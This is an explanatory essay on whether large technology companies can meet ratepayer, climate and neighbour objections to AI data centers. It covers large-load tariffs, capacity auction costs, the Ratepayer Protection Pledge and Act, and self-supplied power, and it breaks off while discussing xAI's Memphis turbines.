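# Meeting climate and ratepayer objections to AI data centers without slowing AI

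## The objections, the offers and the argument

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized computers that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Developers built more than 160 of them in the United States over three years, 70 percent more than in the previous three, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026). Residents, consumer advocates and environmental groups object to their effects on electricity bills, the climate, water supplies and the surrounding land. Developers have responded with concessions in the form of promises, contract terms and legal conditions.

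Some AI-risk advocates oppose data centers because fewer data centers would mean slower AI. They are a smaller group than the other opponents, and their main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. If developers can satisfy everyone else, these advocates may lose most of their allies.

### How much power a data center uses

By 2027, a single advanced rack of computers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. This estimate comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

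Engineers measure a whole site's power demand in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). A 100-megawatt data center can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). American homes use more than that comparison implies. In *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the environmental group Food & Water Watch equates 300 terawatt-hours a year with the use of over 28 million US households, or about 1.2 kilowatts per home on average. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site at full power uses as much as about 82,000 American homes, and a one-gigawatt campus as much as about 820,000.

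Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency expects about 1,000 by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Earlier in the year it had projected 950, or around 3 percent of world electricity demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50 percent in 2025, against 17 percent for all data centers, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. More people use AI, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

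Three percent of world demand is not much, but it is a problem because data centers cluster in a few countries, and in a few places within them. Shah notes that they already used 4 percent of US electricity in 2024. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), an account of the IEA's November outlook on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Those projects would average more than 500 megawatts each, though developers will not build everything they have planned.

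### What an electricity bill pays for

Most of an American household's electricity bill covers four costs. Generation is the cost of fuel and of building and running power plants. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. In some regions, an auction called the capacity market sets that price, and all customers share the cost. Transmission pays for the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and distribution pays for the local wires, poles and transformers that bring it to the home.

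In most of the country, one utility has a monopoly on the local wires, and a state utility commission decides what it may charge. The utility files a proposal, and the commission decides how much money the utility may collect in total, including a profit on its investments, and how to divide that sum among households, businesses and heavy industry. Anyone who pays these regulated rates is a ratepayer. Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and most wholesale power markets, so some of the costs in a state's rates are outside its commission's control.

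A new data center can raise or lower electricity rates. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, for an average price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's yearly costs, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents, because the data center helps pay for existing equipment. If serving it adds $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. If the utility spends that $300 million a year and the data center never switches on, everyone else pays 13 cents.

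All three outcomes are realistic. The IEA finds that new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare power and raise them where supply is tight. It also says that data centers often reserve a bigger grid connection than they need at first and fill it gradually, so utilities have to guess how much to build. Real rates are also not simple averages, because a commission can put data centers in their own customer class and charge them the whole $300 million, if it can work out the figure. Outsiders have trouble checking that figure because contracts between utilities and data center developers are frequently confidential, according to a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings cited by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) in a letter on data centers and energy bills.

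### Who objects, and what they want

On December 8, 2025, more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium, a legal pause on approving and building new data centers. Food & Water Watch organized the letter and sent Congress another on June 11, 2026, with more than 520 signers from 48 states, over twice as many as in December (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The list is a rough gauge of support, since the December signers range from Greenpeace USA to 100 Grannies, a group in Iowa, but polls and street protests are consistent with it.

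The December letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists five harms: electricity use, water use, climate change, electricity costs and job losses. People who agree on such a list can still want quite different things.

Ratepayers and consumer advocates want data centers to cover their own costs. The December signers said that electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, "largely" because of the data center build-out. Microsoft attributes recent increases in residential rates partly to inflation, supply chain constraints and overdue grid upgrades. Whoever is right, the complaint is about money, so a commission could in principle settle it with a rate order.

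Climate groups want lower emissions, and many of them want no new fossil fuel plants at all. According to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of the electricity for US data centers by 2030, and emissions from data centers worldwide to rise by 70 percent. Electricity use is expected to double over about the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by some 15 percent even as the total rose. The total is modest on a world scale, since the IEA earlier projected that data centers would produce about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. Many of the December signers, however, were already campaigning on older issues. They include Frack Action and the Coalition for a Nuclear Free Great Lakes, and if a developer offers a gas plant or a reactor, such groups have reason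 to oppose that as well as the data center.

Neighbors object to the building itself. Laura Beth moved to rural Coweta County, Georgia, in 2023, and early in 2025 read that a developer planned a data center of more than 4.9 million square feet on the land behind her home. Shah reports that Laura Beth started a Facebook group, which more than 8,000 people have joined, and that the county board still approved the project by three votes to two, citing its long-term financial benefits. Noise, light and air pollution come up often in such disputes. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that Memphis residents feared the turbines at a data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would worsen already bad air, and that the civil rights group NAACP sued. Some neighbors would accept a quieter or cleaner site, while others want it built elsewhere or not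 at all.

AI-risk advocates want companies to slow or stop the development of frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time. From their point of view, a data center that used no water, ran on sunlight and cut everyone's bills would be no improvement, and might be worse because it would probably get built sooner. No organization known mainly for work on AI catastrophe is among the December signers. The closest thing to a shared platform is the federal moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt construction until Congress legislates on AI's "economic, environmental, and safety impacts" (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

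These groups overlap, and some people fit none of them. Brookings describes opponents who fear that AI will take jobs, or that large technology companies are gaining too much power over human affairs. They object to AI, but not because they fear it will cause a catastrophe.

### What developers offer

The concessions come in four main kinds:

- Bill protections are electricity rates and contracts that make the data center, and not other customers, pay for the plants and lines it needs.
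- Self-supplied power is generation that a developer builds or pays for to serve its own demand, on site or through the grid.
- Clean-power purchases are deals, usually long-term, to buy the output of wind, solar, nuclear or other low-carbon plants.
- Low-water cooling mostly means closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same liquid instead of evaporating it.

Microsoft, a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers), made one of the fullest statements of the offer in January 2026. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, it promises five things to the places where it builds: to pay its way so that its data centers do not raise local electricity prices, to use as little water as it can and replenish more than it uses, to create jobs for residents, to add to the local tax base, and to invest in local AI training and nonprofits.

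Microsoft's electricity commitment is the best supported. The company says it will ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, and will pay for the transmission and substation work its expansion requires. In Wisconsin it supports a separate rate for "Very Large Customers". In the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation, more than double what it now consumes there. It also rejects the idea that the public should share the cost because AI will benefit everyone, calling this "both unfair and politically unrealistic". But utilities propose rates and commissions approve them, so Microsoft cannot keep its promise on rates by itself.

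Microsoft's five headings don't include emissions or noise, although the company says it will lobby for policies that support sustainable power. Jobs, tax revenue and training are included, but unlike the rest, they compensate a community for accepting a data center without resolving its original complaint. There are also fewer jobs once construction ends. In Washington state, more than 1,300 tradespeople are building Microsoft's data centers, while the company expects its operating sites there to employ a little over 650 people by the end of 2027. Several companies have made a similar promise about costs in the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Brookings argues that such promises need to be enforced.

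### The argument in five steps

Someone who expects the opposition to melt away could reason as follows:

1. The grievances are specific. People object to bills, emissions, water use and the building next door, and not to AI as such.
2. Each grievance has a technical or financial remedy.
3. The remedies are cheap beside the value of AI, so developers can afford them without slowing down.
4. Objectors leave the opposition once a remedy satisfies them.
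5. AI-risk advocates therefore end up alone.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. The grievances may be less specific than they look. The December signers listed job losses alongside water, and a better cooling system would not address their concern about jobs.

A remedy for one objection can also make another worse. On-site gas turbines may spare other customers the cost of a new power plant, but they release exhaust near people's homes. Choosing another site may be the only remedy for someone who does not want 4.9 million square feet of data center behind her garden.

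The largest technology companies can probably afford concessions, but they have less time to spare. Their capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Gas turbines are in short supply, grid connections are slow, and the IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily quicker for data centers at scale. Even an inexpensive concession would slow AI if it took two years, but refusing to concede would also slow it, since local opposition has already delayed or stopped many projects.

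Whether objectors leave depends partly on who speaks for them. In December 2025 the signers wanted a halt "until adequate regulations can be enacted", a demand that could be met. By June 2026 the new coalition behind the campaign had a blunter slogan, "No New Data Centers!" (Food & Water Watch, *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers*, 2026). That same month, in Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*, one of the group's directors called a bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, a "false solution". National organizations may well hold out longer than their supporters, because a household that joined over its electricity bill can drop out when that bill stops rising.

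The last step does not follow from the first four alone. Even if every ratepayer, climate group and neighbor were satisfied, people who fear for their jobs or distrust large technology companies would still have reasons to want AI slowed, and AI-risk advocates could look for allies among them. The steps may also hold for one group and fail for another. A consumer advocate who wins a fair rate might drop out while the climate group that signed the same letter keeps fighting the gas plant. AI-risk advocates would then have fewer allies, but they would still have some.

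## Keeping data center costs off household electricity bills

A data center can raise a household's electricity bill in several ways, and the most common remedy, a special set of terms between the data center and its utility, deals with only some of them. Those terms alone may not settle the complaint about bills, even though it looks the easiest of the complaints about data centers to settle, since it is about money and Microsoft and other companies say they will pay.

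### How the costs reach other customers

Data centers can raise household bills most visibly through new equipment. When a data center asks for service, the utility may need to build a substation, a high-voltage line or a power plant, and it recovers the cost over several decades. Commissions usually divide such costs among groups of customers by a formula, such as each group's share of demand at the busiest hours of the year. Unless the data center's equipment is kept out of that formula, all customers pay part of its cost through their rates.

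Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, says in Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* that utilities are not charging data centers the full cost of upgrades because they want to attract these customers and profit from the boom.

Transmission costs can also cross state lines. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's ratepayers, complained to federal regulators that PJM spreads the cost of transmission for data centers over other customers. Maryland's utility commissioners have no power over the rates a Virginia data center pays, so they can't use those rates to protect Maryland households.

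Other customers can also end up paying for equipment that nobody uses. A developer may cancel after the utility has started building, or close the site after a few years, and the utility will then ask its remaining customers to cover the debt on the substation. Developers often request power from several utilities for a single project, so a utility that built for every request would build far too much.

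Finally, data centers can raise household bills through wholesale markets, even if no new equipment is built. In a capacity auction, every accepted power plant receives the same price. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt-day, which is the price of keeping one megawatt available for one day. New data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, so the auction has to accept more expensive plants and the price doubles to $200. The data centers pay $365 million a year for their own capacity, while existing customers pay an extra $3.65 billion a year because the higher price applies to every megawatt.

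A data center can also raise other people's bills through wholesale energy prices, even if it pays its own bill in full. These prices change through the day. When demand rises, the market draws on plants with higher fuel costs, and those plants set the price for all the power sold at that time.

### What a large-load tariff does

A large-load tariff is a separate set of electricity rates and contract terms for very large customers. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists these tariffs first among its tools against unused equipment and cost shifting to other customers. The survey also describes data centers as relatively insensitive to price, and a customer that cares more about getting power than about its cost will accept strict terms.

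AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, has one of the best-known examples. It stopped signing agreements with new data centers in 2023 because it had more requests than its lines could carry. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff that let it start again. The main clauses are these:

- The tariff applies to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Smaller ones, and other industries, stay on ordinary rates.
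- The data center states how much capacity it wants and pays every month for at least 85 percent of it, whether or not it uses the power. This is a take-or-pay term.
- The obligation lasts 12 years. Up to four of those years can be a ramp-up period, in which the data center grows to its full size.
- A customer that cancels its project, or cannot meet its obligations, pays an exit fee.
- The customer has to show that it has the money to meet all of these terms.

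A tariff's other clauses are worth little without collateral. Developers commonly set up a separate company for each site, and a bankrupt company with no other assets will not pay an exit fee. Many tariffs therefore require collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company.

Once it took effect, the Ohio tariff reduced the power requests pending at AEP Ohio from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, before any data center had paid a bill under it. Many of the dropped requests were probably duplicates or speculative, though some developers may have gone to utilities with easier terms.

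The minimum charge reduces what households pay if a data center leaves. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on equipment for one data center and recovers it at $200 million a year. While the data center pays in full, other customers pay nothing for the equipment. If the data center leaves and no tariff applies, other customers must pay the $200 million a year. If one million households cover 40 percent of that, each pays $80 a year. With an 85 percent minimum charge, the data center still owes $170 million a year, which leaves $30 million for other customers, and each household pays $12.

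Households pay the lower $12 a year only while the contract lasts. Power lines can stay in service for 40 years or more, and utilities recover the cost over much of that time. If the data center leaves in year 13, households go back to paying $80 a year until another customer takes the capacity. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges would bring in $510 million in this example, enough to cover the full cost for only about two and a half years.

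A commission could close the rest of the gap with longer contracts or faster repayment. It could also require utilities to serve large customers only under published tariffs, as *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends. Household advocates could then see whether the minimum charge is 85 percent or 50 percent.

### Capacity prices

AEP Ohio's tariff covers the utility's own wires. Other companies own the power plants, and customers pay for capacity at a price that depends on PJM's auction. The 85 percent clause has no effect on that price. If the price rises by $50 per megawatt-day, a household whose demand peaks at 3 kilowatts pays about $55 more a year (0.003 megawatts × $50 × 365 days), even if the data center in the example meets every term of its contract. That is over four times the $12 the household would pay if the data center left.

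Recent increases have been much bigger than $50. PJM's capacity price for most of its region was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 and about $270 for the following year. For the year beginning June 2027 it is about $333, and it would be higher without a price cap. The first increase alone would cost the same household about $264 a year if its supplier passed it all on. Not every supplier does. Some utilities in the region own power plants, which also earn the higher price, and commissions can use that income to offset customers' costs.

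PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks the market for abuses and design faults, recalculated the capacity auctions without data centers' current and forecast demand. For the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, it attributed $23.1 billion of capacity costs, about half the total, to data centers.

The $23.1 billion estimate is reasonable, but it only measures the effect of removing data center demand. When supply is tight, removing any large block of demand lowers the price, so the same calculation would also attribute a high cost to air conditioners. Supply was tight partly because old power plants were closing and new ones were waiting years to connect to the grid. Still, data centers account for most of the recent growth in PJM's expected demand, and growth is the part of demand that commissions and developers can affect. Part of the demand in the calculation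 was only a forecast, so some of the $23.1 billion is the cost of preparing for data centers that may never open.

Relief would be slow even if every company started paying immediately. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitor, told Inside Climate News in March 2026 that households would wait at least about two years to see an effect, because PJM had already held the auctions for the years before 2028.

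PJM has proposed a more direct remedy. Starting with the capacity auction for 2029/2030, it would exclude new large customers that do not bring their own supply from the demand the auction has to meet, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Those customers would then have much less influence on the price households pay. They would also have no claim on the capacity households are paying for, so the proposal pushes developers toward self-supplied power and flexible connections.

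### Do data centers raise bills on average?

Evidence supports the developers' argument that new customers can lower the average price by helping to pay for existing equipment. *Federal Transmission Pricing* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that new demand need not raise rates for existing customers.

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared states' electricity use and inflation-adjusted prices between 2019 and 2024. Prices tended to fall where use grew most. On average, 10 percent growth in a state's use was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, a difference of about $60 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

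This is a correlation among states, and it covers all growth in demand, including from factories and oil fields. Cheap electricity attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand rather than resulted from it. The period also ended before the jump in PJM's capacity price affected customers' bills.

By contrast, research from MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research found that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised average retail electricity prices by 2.7 percent, as Jones (2026) reports in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*. The increase was 2.1 percent for households, 2.8 percent for commercial customers and 4.2 percent for industry. At average US prices in 2024, each of these three increases comes to about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Industry's percentage is higher because it pays less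 per unit to begin with. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays about $35 more.

These findings are compatible because data centers are not spread evenly and, as the IEA found, the effect depends on how much spare power a grid has. A memo on the website of CloudHQ, a data center developer, concedes that the benefit of spreading fixed costs may not appear when new equipment is expensive compared with the system's average cost, or when the utility must pay for it before the demand arrives.

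Both conditions are becoming more common. Jones cites a 2026 federal study that put data centers at 4.7 percent of US electricity use in 2024 and projected between 9.5 and 15.3 percent by 2030. A study of the years up to 2024 mostly covers grids that could absorb a few more data centers, so its findings may not apply well to building for two or three times as many. The historical average also matters less to a household than the terms its own utility signs.

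### Paying in advance and paying for price increases

A tariff can leave other customers exposed to unpaid costs if a data center leaves, so one improvement is to collect the money before building anything. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel wants data centers to pay 100 percent of the cost of network upgrades up front, with credits where appropriate, and to keep paying for their use of the system afterward. If a data center then leaves, the utility has no unpaid upgrade costs to pass on to households.

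A federal pricing policy from 1994 may prevent regulators from charging a data center for both its share of the existing transmission network and the new lines it needs. Suppose that share is $30 million a year and the new lines cost $50 million a year. Charging for both would bring in $80 million a year, but if regulators can charge for only one, the most they can collect is $50 million. Other customers then don't pay for the new lines, but the data center contributes nothing toward the existing network, and that contribution is the main reason a new customer could lower their bills.

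The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, wrote the policy to stop utilities from charging twice for the same capacity. In the trade publication Utility Dive, Peskoe argues that a data center's payments for the existing network and for its expansion cover different costs, and that FERC should amend the policy if the policy forbids collecting both. He seems right about the economics, because a large customer that uses both the old lines and the new ones creates both costs.

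A data center would affect wholesale electricity prices even if it paid for all the grid equipment it needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few companies that have offered to do anything about this. In February 2026 it promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centers need and to help bring enough new generation online to match their demand. It said that until that generation is ready, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its data centers raise prices, and would cover the increase. For computing capacity it leases in other companies' data centers, it promised only to explore further steps.

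Compensating customers for the price increase a data center causes is the right goal, but it's hard to do. Someone has to estimate what the price would have been without the data center, and PJM's market monitor and a developer's consultant are unlikely to agree. The money then has to reach the affected customers, who may be served by dozens of utilities in several states.

In the auction example above, a 1,000-megawatt data center pays $73 million a year for its own capacity, while its share of the increase in everyone else's costs is $730 million. A company that took the promise literally in such a market would do better to build a power plant as fast as it could. Encouraging this may be the promise's main value, because new supply prevents the price increase, so nobody has to estimate it or compensate customers for it.

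### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. President Trump said that day that data centers "need some P.R. help."

The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists the pledge's five commitments, three of which directly concern electricity bills. Companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their demand and pay its full cost. They will pay for all the new lines and network upgrades their data centers require. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and infrastructure provided for them whether they use it or not. The other two commitments concern local jobs and the use of backup generators when the grid is short of power.

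On paper, the pledge covers nearly every way a data center raises other people's bills. The take-or-pay term deals with unused equipment, and new supply would hold down capacity prices if it comes online when the data center does. But the pledge does not define new generation, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. A company might count a contract with a plant already under construction, which would have served other customers anyway. The pledge also does not address competition for natural gas, copper and turbines, which can raise utilities' costs everywhere.

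In July 2026, more than 200 utilities, cooperatives, developers and states joined. The White House now counts over 300 signatories, which together deliver about 80 percent of the power used by American homes and businesses. Anthropic is not on the White House's published list of companies.

The White House's July announcement, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, credits the pledge with large savings. In Indiana, the utility NiSource's deals with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, would return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years, or about $93 million a year. In Georgia, the typical household would save more than $100 a year.

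These examples are hard to add up because they cover different costs. In Wisconsin, data center developers are to cover all their facilities' energy and infrastructure costs. In Louisiana, the announcement says only that Meta pays all the costs of connecting its data center, and a connection is a small part of what a very large site needs.

Outsiders cannot check some of the figures. The White House credits an agreement between Amazon and the utility Entergy with roughly $2 billion in benefits to customers in Mississippi. But *In the Dark*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that often opposes such projects, notes that the key rate filings are confidential, so the public cannot verify whether data centers are covering the costs they cause. It also finds that some of Entergy's system costs are due to be added to ordinary customers' bills. The savings may be real, and regulators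 could help the public trust them by publishing the filings.

Enforcement is the pledge's main weakness. The pledge is voluntary, although Trump had called it mandatory, and Inside Climate News notes that companies can drop out at any time. Perkins Coie finds that the only penalties are political pressure and damage to a company's reputation. The White House responds that governors, utilities, developers and technology companies have all signed, so everyone who matters has made a commitment. Their signatures make cooperation easier, since a utility that has signed will find it awkward to refuse a data center's offer to pay. But they give households no right to complain if the signatories all fall short. The state commissions that approve rates are not among the groups that signed, and a governor's signature does not bind them.

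Still, the pledge can matter if it turns into contracts. *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from the energy news outlet Latitude Media, describes the new data center tariffs as essentially binding versions of the pledge. A company that has publicly promised to pay for unused power will have trouble telling a commission that an 85 percent minimum charge is unfair.

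### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress tried to write the pledge's main principle into law. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. The version it passed set out a standard under which data centers of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full cost of the generation, transmission and distribution upgrades they require.

The standard would not have been binding. The bill would have amended the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, under which Congress can set standards that state commissions have to consider. PYMNTS's *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action* (2026) confirms that commissions could have rejected this one. A commission that held a hearing, listened to its utility and kept its existing rates would have complied with the act.

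Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, supported the version of the Ratepayer Protection Act that a House committee considered in June. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the industry liked the bill less after changes in July. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* objected that the standard in the final version would not have covered a steel mill using 100 megawatts, even though the mill puts the same demand on the grid as a data center using that much.

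On September 17, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a quick vote on the House bill. He said it did not go far enough and offered his own, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports. On September 30, the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favor of advancing the House bill, but it needed 60 votes. All the Republicans and four Democrats voted in favor.

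Choosing between the House bill and Heinrich's alternative, the GRID Savings Act, was harder than either party suggested. The House bill covered power plants, transmission and local wires but left the decision to each state, while Heinrich's bill covered only transmission and gave the job to FERC. Supporters of the House bill argued that a federal benchmark would influence state commissions while respecting their authority over retail rates. They had a point, since many commissions follow one another's decisions.

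By then, many states were already shifting to large-load tariffs. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the House bill would "largely reinforce" that shift. Encouraging states to do what many are already doing has some value, but the bill's opponents had good grounds for calling it weak. Even a mandatory version would not have addressed the effect of data centers' demand on capacity auction prices, because it charged them only for upgrades.

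### The new federal law and a possible exemption

Two months later Congress passed a stronger measure as part of a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. Most of the law speeds up permits for energy projects, including gas pipelines, solar farms and power lines, and most environmental groups opposed it. Heinrich was one of its four main sponsors.

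The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades needed to serve them (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Utilities will have to report their sales to data centers separately, and states can use the revenue to lower other customers' rates. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, another sponsor, told ABC News that both existing and new data centers will have to pay (*How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026).

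Heinrich's office estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than without the law. The increase averages $3.5 billion a year nationwide, which would save each household around $11 a year if households received 40 percent of the benefit. In PJM alone, the market monitor attributes an average of $7.7 billion a year in capacity costs to data centers. Transmission is worth fixing, but for a household in Ohio or Maryland the capacity auction is the larger problem, and the estimate from Heinrich's office does not include it.

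Some data centers may also escape the law's requirement. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill by unanimous consent. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, quotes a Bloomberg report that the bill would let some data centers avoid paying for grid upgrades. The exemption would cover those that "primarily provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications-related services."

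An AI data center does not obviously fit that description, but Earthjustice warns, in an analysis Johnson quotes, that the wording could cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earthjustice acknowledges that the effect is uncertain. It and Johnson, who writes a climate campaigning blog, are both critics of the original law, and regulators might read the exemption much more narrowly. The House will probably vote on December 8, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority.

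## Developers who build or pay for their own power supply

A data center that brings its own power does not have to compete with households for scarce electricity. Supply is already short in PJM's region, where the capacity auction for the year beginning June 2027 fell 6,600 megawatts below PJM's reserve target, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Self-supplied power can ease that shortage and hold down the capacity price, but only if it adds to the supply, which some of it does not.

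### New plants, restarted plants and plants already running

Some developers build a power plant at the data center site. Oracle has done this on a large scale, mainly because a new grid connection in Texas can take five to seven years. In July 2025 it made a deal with Bloom Energy for fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Bloom promises to power an entire data center within 90 days. In October Oracle added 2.3 gigawatts of small gas engines across several Texas sites.

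Other developers pay for new plants elsewhere on the grid, and the data center draws its power through the grid. Google has contracts that will add more than 7,800 megawatts of generation in Texas. SB Energy, which is developing a campus for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, has committed to build enough generation and storage to cover most of the site's demand. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states proposed a collective version of this approach, urging PJM to hold a one-off auction of 15-year contracts for new plants and to charge data centers more of the cost.

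A third group of deals involves plants that already exist. Google is backing the restart of Duane Arnold, an Iowa nuclear plant that closed in 2020. Amazon buys power from Susquehanna, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was running long before the deal.

New plants and restarted ones add supply. Paying to keep an old plant open adds supply only from the date it would otherwise have closed, and buying the output of a plant that would have stayed open anyway adds none. Suppose a region has 100,000 megawatts of power plants and its customers need 98,000, so it has 2,000 to spare. If a data center buys all the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor there, the remaining plants can supply 99,000 megawatts to customers who still need 98,000, which leaves 1,000 to spare. The region would have lost the same amount of spare capacity if the data center had bought its power on the market.

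The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as quoted by the American Public Power Association, calls for "new or otherwise additive" generation. A contract with a reactor that is already running is hard to describe that way. Even a new plant can displace another if it takes a turbine or a place in the connection queue that a different developer would have used.

### Costs that self-supply can still pass on

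All power plants break down sometimes. Suppose a 300-megawatt data center runs on its own turbines and keeps a grid connection for emergencies. If the turbines fail on the hottest afternoon in July, the grid has to supply 300 megawatts at once, which requires keeping other plants in reserve. A proper standby charge would make the data center pay for that reserve. If the utility bills it only for the energy it takes from the grid, which is almost none in a normal month, other customers pay instead. A data center with no grid connection doesn't impose this cost on other customers, but it has to buy spare generators.

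Transmission charges have a similar weakness because a data center next to its own plant may draw nothing from the grid during the busy hours that often determine each customer's share of the cost. In 2024 two utility companies, AEP and Exelon, told federal regulators that Amazon's plan to take power directly from Susquehanna could shift as much as $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers. Both companies earn money on transmission, which may have influenced their estimate, but the reasoning is sound. Regulators rejected the direct arrangement, and Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, replaced it with one that delivers the power through the grid.

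Fuel is harder to deal with, because a data center that isn't connected to the grid still buys gas in the same market as everyone else, and no tariff or pledge covers the cost to other customers if this raises gas prices. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each megawatt-hour. If data centers pushed up the price of gas by $1 per million Btu, electricity from that plant would cost $7 more per megawatt-hour. If gas plants set the electricity price in every hour, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay up to $70 more. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, expects the United States to add between 6.6 and 13.7 gigawatts of gas plants a year through 2030, compared with a recent average of 5.7.

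Households can also end up paying when a utility builds power plants for a developer, whereas a developer that owns its plant outright carries that risk itself. Entergy is spending about $20 billion on power infrastructure for Meta's data center in Louisiana under a 20-year agreement. At a hearing in October 2026, an Entergy executive conceded that ordinary customers could face costs if Meta left early, and even if it stayed for the full term, because some of the plants would not be paid off by then. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, adds that Entergy still expects the project to save other customers $4 billion over two decades but does not guarantee it.

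### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Developers like on-site gas mainly because they can get it running quickly. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney cites an estimate from Cleanview, an energy data firm, that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt site a year early would bring in $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue, so an inefficient generator that is available now can easily pay for itself.

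On-site gas generation can address complaints about electricity bills while worsening those about climate and air pollution. A gas turbine that doesn't use its waste heat emits about half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, roughly a third more than the US average for electricity.

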